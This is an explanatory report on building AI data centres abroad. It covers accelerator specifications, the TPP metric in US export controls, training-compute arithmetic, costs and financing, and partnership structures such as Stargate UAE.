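# AI data centres abroad: partnerships, export controls and national-security review

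## What is being built, and who takes part

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds thousands of specialised chips for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Companies and governments are building them in many countries, including in the Gulf states and South-East Asia. US companies design most of the chips, which gives the US government a say over where they go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees these exports by enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2022, exporters have needed a BIS licence to send the most powerful chips to China, and the rules now also cover other destinations and some customers who only rent the chips.

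This subject raises three questions. Why do the most capable AI models need so much money and so much computing capacity in so few places? Who owns, pays for and uses the data centres outside the United States? Does the law control the chip, the country, the buyer or remote use of the chip?

### Inside the building

An AI data centre is built to run accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The Californian company NVIDIA makes the best-known accelerators. Its H100, from the "Hopper" generation, went on sale in 2022, and the "Blackwell" generation followed. People in the industry call the capacity of these chips "compute" and measure it in chips, operations or electrical power.

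Accelerators work in groups. The server described in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) holds eight Blackwell chips with a total of 1,440 gigabytes of fast memory, plus two ordinary processors, and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. NVIDIA's denser GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell chips in one liquid-cooled rack, where each chip can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, twice the rate of the H100's equivalent link. Other networks join the racks into a cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips. The wiring matters because chips that share a job must keep passing partial results to one another and are idle while they wait for data.

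To keep the servers running, the site also has storage, a grid connection, batteries, backup generators that rarely start, and cooling equipment. Cooling uses about 7 per cent of the electricity at efficient "hyperscale" (very large) data centres and over 30 per cent at less efficient ones that firms run for themselves, according to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

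### Why size comes in megawatts

Developers usually state the size of a site as the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts). Floor area is a poor measure because one rack may hold 72 accelerators and another none. A chip count goes out of date when the owner replaces the chips, and it doesn't distinguish old chips from new ones. The power supply is harder to change, and it limits how many chips of any generation can run at once.

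One megawatt would run roughly 70 eight-chip Blackwell servers at their maximum draw, or 560 chips, if nothing else used any power. A one-gigawatt site could run about 520,000 chips if cooling took 7 per cent of the power, or about 390,000 if it took 30 per cent. Storage and the wider network would lower both figures somewhat. Developers do not always say whether the announced gigawatts cover the whole site or only the computing equipment, so two projects of the same announced size can differ a good deal in computing capacity.

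Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that they will use 950 by 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Running at full load all year, the 5-gigawatt campus that the United Arab Emirates and the United States plan in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or 9 per cent of the worldwide total for 2025.

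### Training and inference

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference runs the finished model for each user's question or task. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, is expensive largely because it occupies a great many chips on a single job. Inference consists of many separate jobs, which an operator can spread over several sites.

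The speed of arithmetic usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from its memory, usually limits inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, draws this distinction in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which warned against large sales. The H200, the chip at issue, has the same processor as the H100 and does arithmetic no faster, but it serves users better because it has more and faster memory. Its bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, against 3.4 for the H100, according to *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm.

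NVIDIA has advertised its Blackwell rack as 30 times faster at inference than Hopper chips. IFP objected that the comparison used less precise arithmetic for Blackwell, assumed large networks that most jobs do not need, and measured speed per chip when buyers care about speed per dollar. IFP estimated that the H200, a Hopper chip, nearly matched Blackwell per dollar on many jobs, while Blackwell was up to five times better on the jobs that suit it most. NVIDIA quotes SemiAnalysis measurements from April 2026 that fall towards the upper end of that range, at about 2 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a Blackwell B200 and 9 cents on an H100. However, the two chips ran different software in that test, and the H100 lacks the H200's faster memory.

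### Total processing performance

Export rules need one number for the power of a chip. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, and its definition appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, so the datasheet speed in teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) can stand in for 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip contains several processing units, their values are summed.

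The formula includes bit length because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's accelerators can use 16-bit (FP16) or 8-bit (FP8) numbers, and Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers (FP4). Each step down roughly doubles the speed and usually makes the results less exact. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels the gain, so a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating much by quoting its speed in another format. If formats give different ratings, the highest counts.

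Many of the speeds on manufacturers' datasheets assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, which doubles the figure. BIS counts only the speed on "dense" data, without skipping. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits with sparsity, so its dense speed is half that, 989.5 teraFLOPS, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, from the rental firm Spheron, gives the same dense speed to the nearest whole number.

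NVIDIA rates its eight-chip Blackwell server at 36 petaFLOPS (36,000 teraFLOPS) for dense 8-bit calculations, or 4,500 teraFLOPS per chip. Multiplying that by the bit length of 8 gives each chip a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood tabulates the chip's dense speeds in the other formats, which give the same TPP. Blackwell chips in the liquid-cooled rack run at higher power and reach 40,000.

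| Chip | Format | Dense speed (teraFLOPS) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Blackwell (B200 server) | FP16 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 |
| Blackwell (B200 server) | FP8 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| Blackwell (B200 server) | FP4 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | FP16 | 2,500 | 16 | 40,000 |

The 2023 rule places a data-centre chip in its strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold, and the B200's is 7.5 times. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. IFP's statement that the H100 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold is consistent with the 1,600 figure.

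TPP can also be added up across a site, so analysts can use it to compare clusters that mix chip generations. In June 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips in its "Colossus" fleet. The H100s and H200s made up 87 per cent of the chips but contributed about 3.2 billion of the fleet's roughly 4.4 billion TPP, or 72 per cent. BIS now uses such totals in its regulations. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Those B200s would fill 42 servers and draw about 600 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of the power used by a gigawatt site.

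TPP is an incomplete measure of a chip's usefulness. It leaves out memory, so the H100 and the H200 score the same. It also leaves out networking. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, projects that about 32,800 Blackwell chips in racks would train a very large model four times as fast as the same number of H100s, although their TPP is only 2.5 times as high. Software also affects performance. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power on paper than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip of 2025. IFP argues that the gap is wider in practice because Huawei's software fails more often.

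### The parties

NVIDIA designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a foundry (chip manufacturer) in Taiwan, produces both Hopper and Blackwell. Packaging firms join each processor to its stacks of memory, and server makers build the packages into machines.

A developer finds the land, power and permits for a data centre, puts up the building, and often stays on as landlord. A cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, fills buildings with servers and rents out the computing over a network. An AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains frontier models, often on rented capacity. Whoever rents capacity is the tenant, and a tenant does not have to own the building or the chips. Much of the money can come from a sovereign fund, which is a state-owned investment fund such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

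Two governments are involved alongside these companies. The host state is the country where the data centre is located. It controls the land and the grid connection, and its police and courts have authority over the site. The supplier state is the country whose law governs the export of the chips, which for most accelerators is the United States.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs accelerators, runs a cloud business and trains models. Unrelated parties can also split the roles at a single site. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme that BIS never enforced, sorted the world into tiers. It allowed for different parties to own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the computer systems and use the compute (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

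Much of the law's difficulty comes from this division of roles. A chip may stay in the building named in its licence while a company in another country does all the work on it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes such remote access as using the power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting, without receiving the chips. Diversion is a separate problem, in which the goods themselves move to a user or country that the rules forbid. Because a buyer in Singapore may belong to a group in Beijing, officials also look for the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

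### How far US law reaches, and its new vocabulary

US law can reach almost every stage of production, from design, fabrication and packaging to the finished server, even when the work is done abroad, because the designers are mostly American and foreign factories depend on US software and equipment. The main instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under the EAR when they derive from US technology. BIS expanded the rule's use in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). An advanced chip covered by the rule remains covered after a foreign firm builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review (2026). Since November 2026, foundries and packagers anywhere have also needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS's rules do not recognise the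 designer as approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The most recent of these texts, including *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to make this change. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order did not change the legal scope, and that earlier rules keep the old term unless an agency amends them. Some agencies still write "AI", according to Lauren Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities,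 but an "advanced SI semiconductor" in a BIS rule is an accelerator such as the H100.

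## Why training a frontier model takes concentrated computing power and capital

AI developers keep building larger clusters because their models have so far improved as more computation went into training them. The improvement has been regular enough to plan around.

### Scaling laws

Researchers measured the effect by training many models of different sizes and recording each one's "loss", a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Loss (L) falls as training compute (C) rises, roughly according to a power law:

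L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the results. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above L₀, and removing 11 per cent of what remains takes another tenfold increase. Because the curve is smooth, a developer can use a series of small runs to forecast the result of a very large one before paying for it.

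Extra compute is best used to increase model size and training data together. Under "Chinchilla" scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A model eight times larger therefore takes about 64 times the compute, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI.

A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful product. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many users, and a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding. OpenAI then stopped its practice of making each GPT about a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

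### From parameters to chip-days

A simple formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in the main phase of training, which developers call pretraining:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. At about six operations per parameter per token, INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²² operations. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only those active parameters.

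xAI's Grok 4 has the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It dates from July 2025, and developers have probably passed it since. The next step is to convert operations into time:

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. It is often about 30 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. At 30 per cent, an H100 with a peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second completes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 19.5 million H100-days, or 195 days on 100,000 chips.

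In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, the same run would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts a lower figure for the most expensive run to date, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. His estimates count only hardware wear and energy. That figure is still about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023.

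A developer could train a model on fewer chips for longer, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks this trend could end after 2027. Developers would then have to slow down, buy more chips or link more sites.

### Why the chips have to work closely together

Each training step uses a large batch of text, split among the chips. Each chip computes proposed changes to the model's parameters, called gradients, and the chips combine these at the end of the step. No chip can start on the next batch until the parameters are updated, so one slow connection can delay them all.

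A frontier model is also too large for a single chip. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, which take up 4 terabytes at 16 bits each and would fill the memory of 22 Blackwell chips, not counting working data. Developers therefore split the model, dividing single multiplications among neighbouring chips and assigning different layers to different groups of chips. These chips exchange data many times within every step, so this traffic stays inside a rack or a building, whereas gradients need to travel only once per step.

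Very large batches would reduce the number of training steps, but the benefit falls off sharply above a certain size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations with batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Processing 2,000 trillion tokens then takes 1.8 million steps, so each step can take only 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.

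### Training across distant sites

Data centres exchange gradients so seldom during training that a developer can split a training run between sites if the links are fast enough. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites under its own direction, while xAI trained Grok 3 in one place. NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart.

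Epoch AI's much larger example divides 10 gigawatts among 23 sites near existing power stations in the eastern United States. The sites are joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and train a model with 72 trillion parameters. A signal travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is a minor problem. Sending the gradients is harder and requires a link of 6,000 terabits per second. With that link, each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, which lengthens training by 5 per cent at most. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings.

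Training across an ocean is harder. The MAREA cable between the United States and Spain carries 200 terabits per second. Each exchange in the 72-trillion-parameter example would take about six seconds over that cable, longer than the calculation at each step. Exchanging gradients for a model the size of Behemoth would take less than 0.2 seconds, but the developer would have to reserve the whole cable.

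Sites with slow links need a different method. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts traffic between sites by up to 500-fold. The copies drift apart as they train separately, which wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from published results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute.

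A newer version, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), lets the sites combine results without waiting for one another. Douillard's team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the conventional one. A 12-billion-parameter model is tiny by frontier standards, so the experiment does not show how much quality a frontier model would lose.

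Volunteers and small companies have also pooled chips over the public internet, but their largest pretraining runs have used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Large companies still prefer a single campus because each long-distance link can fail and each extra site needs its own permits and grid negotiations. Epoch AI expects them to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to split projects of more than 10 gigawatts across several sites.

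### 100,000 chips, worked through

Suppose a developer orders 100,000 Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks that draw about 140 kilowatts each:

100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,400 racks

1,400 × 140 kW = 196 MW

Cooling and electrical losses add to the site's power demand. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan allows nearly 200 kilowatts per rack in total, which would bring this site to about 275 megawatts. About 40 per cent of the power at a typical AI data centre goes to the accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

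At about $3 million a rack, the cluster's equipment costs $4.2 billion. Its buildings, at $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment, add about $2.4 billion. With 8-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation, the cluster could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 39 days. Its total processing performance is 4 billion, more than 300 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing.

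### What a gigawatt costs

The newest general estimate comes from May 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical US site with a gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion, and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. Spread over the life of the equipment, the whole bill comes to about $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60 per cent. Epoch AI also publishes the rates it uses to turn each kind of capital into a yearly cost, and working backwards from them gives an approximate split:

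| Item | Cost per gigawatt of computing equipment ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | 21 |
| Network between the servers | 3 |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land | 14 |
| **Total with power from the grid** | **38** |
| New power station and transmission lines | 4 |
| **Total with new power supply** | **42** |

The figure for new power is a rough guide because it comes from a single campus in Ohio, where the developer plans a $33 billion power station and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for about 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the data centre alone was higher, at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the investment firm Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, roughly in line with the table.

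The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment remains worth running for three years and $7 billion if it does for seven. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year at average US industrial prices, so even free power would reduce the bill by just 7 per cent. A host country therefore has more to gain from supplying a lot of power quickly than from supplying it cheaply. Supplying that much power can be hard, because the full Abu Dhabi campus could use as much as a quarter of current UAE demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

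Construction costs vary between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a 400-megawatt site at about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. But chips make up most of the total cost, and a foreign site that uses American accelerators saves little on them.

### Who pays

Only a few companies can spend on this scale. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. By the autumn, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone expected to spend up to $740 billion, according to Fortune. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at those four and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Investment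 in US computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

AI laboratories mostly rent their data centres. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the Ohio campus, which SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate. The first 800 megawatts should start in 2028, and construction should continue until 2032. If the 10-gigawatt figure covers the whole site, the campus would support perhaps 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, at a cost of a little over $300 billion excluding the power station.

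OpenAI could not lease SB Energy's data centre campus on its own credit. NVIDIA is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). NVIDIA has also reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lost value if OpenAI leaves, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell. NVIDIA, which supplies OpenAI's chips, therefore carries much of the risk that OpenAI will fail.

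Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows similar commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the total value of its named computing contracts at about $800 billion. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic can leave some of the contracts early. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nonetheless concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier computing from growing.

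### The largest clusters

Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Several tenants or jobs may share a site, so its power capacity is only an upper limit on what one training run there could use.

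Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's chips. In June 2026 it found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The figures below are its estimates for selected sites, including projections for dates after June.

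| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,100,000 | July 2026 |
| New Carlisle | United States | 820,000 | June 2026 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 490,000 | October 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 250,000 | December 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 | January 2026 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | April 2026 |

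*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the locations in its database do not show who uses the machines. The Malaysian site has more capacity than Alibaba's in China, but its size alone does not show which country's companies benefit.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of this, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and training took a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later, and the company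 planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of research and training spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. Final runs took up 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest paid for experiments, practice data and models that the companies never released.

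These figures weaken the case for putting all the chips in one place. A final run needs tightly linked chips, but a laboratory can divide hundreds of smaller experiments among several sites. The need for capital does not fall in the same way, because the laboratory must pay for failed experiments as well as the successful run.

### Objections to the case for concentration

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a developer with a modest cluster can now train models that only the richest companies could have trained a few years ago. But the company with the largest cluster can use the same improvements to train an even better model. So far, cheaper computing has led to more spending. Anthropic's compute bill has been growing about fourfold a year, and Axios describes the same pattern across the industry, with usage rising faster than costs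 fall.

Copying the leaders does not remove the cost of experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and that large laboratories also learn from small ones. The objection that frontier training doesn't need concentrated computing power would be much stronger if extra scale stopped producing better models. GPT-4.5 gave some reason to expect this for pretraining, but laboratories have continued to increase their total compute.

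Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, pose a harder problem for governments. In cybersecurity they trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A country that can accept such a delay needs only enough chips to run a model. Someone still has to train it, and some developers of open models rely on frontier models to do so. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Control of the largest clusters may therefore provide a lead of months, but it does little to keep older capabilities from spreading.

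The third objection is that inference, which operators can spread over many sites, already takes up about half of OpenAI's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity suited to inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the best, also consists largely of inference. For INTELLECT-2, a model that volunteers helped to train in this way, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the parameters.

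Much of the industry's future computing could thus sit in moderately sized sites in several countries, but very few companies would own the chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes research finding that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even if training were spread across several locations. Pretraining still needs large blocks of closely linked chips, although a developer can divide them among a few sites with fast private connections. Splitting up the Abu Dhabi campus, for example, would not by itself rule out training there.

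Some foreign sites will be large enough to train a frontier model on their own. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If OpenAI used all of them for one training run at 30 per cent utilisation, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days.

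## How data-centre partnerships abroad are structured

The companies and governments behind data centres abroad often announce their partners long before they settle the terms. OpenAI, for example, needs a contract for the chips at Stargate UAE to train a model there, and by mid-September 2026 it had reportedly not signed one.

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together, sharing its costs, profits and losses, though news reports tend to use the term for any data-centre partnership. The original Stargate, in the United States, is a joint venture. Its owners are OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters. The Next Web (2026) also lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company. Stargate UAE has a looser structure. The Emirati government's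 launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), gives each partner a separate job and does not mention shared ownership.

### Roles and contracts

One company may own the land and building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the computing capacity. An operator keeps the machines running, installs the software and controls who can log in. Lenders finance whatever the owners do not pay themselves. Governments may also sign agreements about who can take on any of these roles.

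A lease gives a tenant the use of a building, or part of its space and power, for a fixed number of years in return for rent. The tenant may bring its own servers. Renting space in one building to several tenants is called colocation. OpenAI's 20-year agreement for the Ohio campus is a lease.

In an advance purchase of capacity, the customer commits to buy a stated amount of computing, measured in megawatts or chips, before the machines are running. It commonly has to pay for the full amount even if it doesn't use it all. The seller supplies the chips and keeps them working.

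Either contract can help finance construction, because lenders will advance money against payments that a solvent customer has promised. A letter of intent or "preliminary framework" is worth much less to them, since both sides can usually withdraw.

A reciprocal investment pledge is a promise by the host country's investors to invest in the supplier state as well. Reports describe the Emirati pledge in two ways. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that the UAE would fund American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025), summarising The Wall Street Journal. The New York Times, as quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*, described a match in dollars. The two measures give different totals if a gigawatt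 of capacity costs more in one country than in the other.

### Stargate UAE: a state-backed developer with American operators

Two projects in Abu Dhabi often go by the same name. The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned 5-gigawatt complex that President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled on 15 May 2025. Stargate UAE, which the companies behind it launched a week later, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first phase of the campus.

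G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's data-centre division, Khazna, is the developer and landlord, while another division, Core42, runs chips and sells computing. According to the launch statement, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. NVIDIA supplies Blackwell GB300 chips, and Cisco supplies networking and security. SoftBank is a partner with no stated role. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* reports that South Korea has also joined, but does not say what it will do.

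G42 is paying for the buildings, but it is less clear who pays for the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (a directory entry, updated 18 November 2026) lists G42 as the chips' likely owner and OpenAI as their user. Judging by reported export agreements, it adds, G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year. That number matches G42's share in SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, in which the UAE could import 500,000 chips a year, with 20 per cent for G42 and the rest for American companies.

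Press reports call the missing contract a lease, but what OpenAI would be signing depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns them, the contract would have to cover the use of G42's machines as well as its building, which would make it partly an advance purchase of capacity.

The sources also differ on the site's area. The launch statement gives 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), a figure Reuters still used in September 2026. Cabral gives 19.2 square kilometres, which The Next Web rounds to 19. All the figures describe the whole campus, not the 1-gigawatt cluster. The gap might exist because the smaller figure leaves out the campus's planned science park, but neither outlet says so.

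The cost figures vary more, mainly because they cover different things. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said in January 2026 that the campus would cost "more than $30 billion". Cabral reported this as the price of a 5-gigawatt Stargate UAE. Later reports give about $30 billion for the 1-gigawatt cluster alone, which is much more plausible. Spread over 5 gigawatts, $30 billion would be $6 billion per gigawatt, less than half of Epoch AI's $14 billion estimate for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land in the United States. At Epoch AI's total estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $190 billion. The highest figure per gigawatt comes from Fakti.bg's *OpenAI замразява мегасделка за дата център в Абу Даби*, a Bulgarian summary of a later Wall Street Journal report.

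| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $20 billion or somewhat more | First forecast, spring 2025, scope unclear | Cabral |
| More than $30 billion | The minister's figure, January 2026, for the "campus" | Cabral |
| $30 billion | The 1-gigawatt cluster | The Straits Times |
| $37.9 billion | Capital cost of 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and its site, projected for early 2028 | Epoch AI |
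| At least $50 billion | Servers and infrastructure for any gigawatt | Fakti.bg |

### How much of the campus exists

Construction of the cluster began in 2025, and the companies promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In December 2025, Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala said the first phase would be finished in the third quarter. Khazna later told Bloomberg it would deliver the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, an executive at a state AI company said that work had "never stopped" during the war with Iran and that the first 200 megawatts were almost complete, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 18 November.

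The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026. No other source gives that figure, and it may include buildings for tenants other than OpenAI. The embassy also reports that the first batch of advanced NVIDIA chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, but does not say which data centre received them.

Two estimates of the first phase's computing power agree. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) projected about 100,000 NVIDIA chips. That many Blackwell chips would draw roughly 200 megawatts, so the figure fits the first phase but is far too low for a full gigawatt. Their combined processing power also matches Epoch AI's estimate of 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

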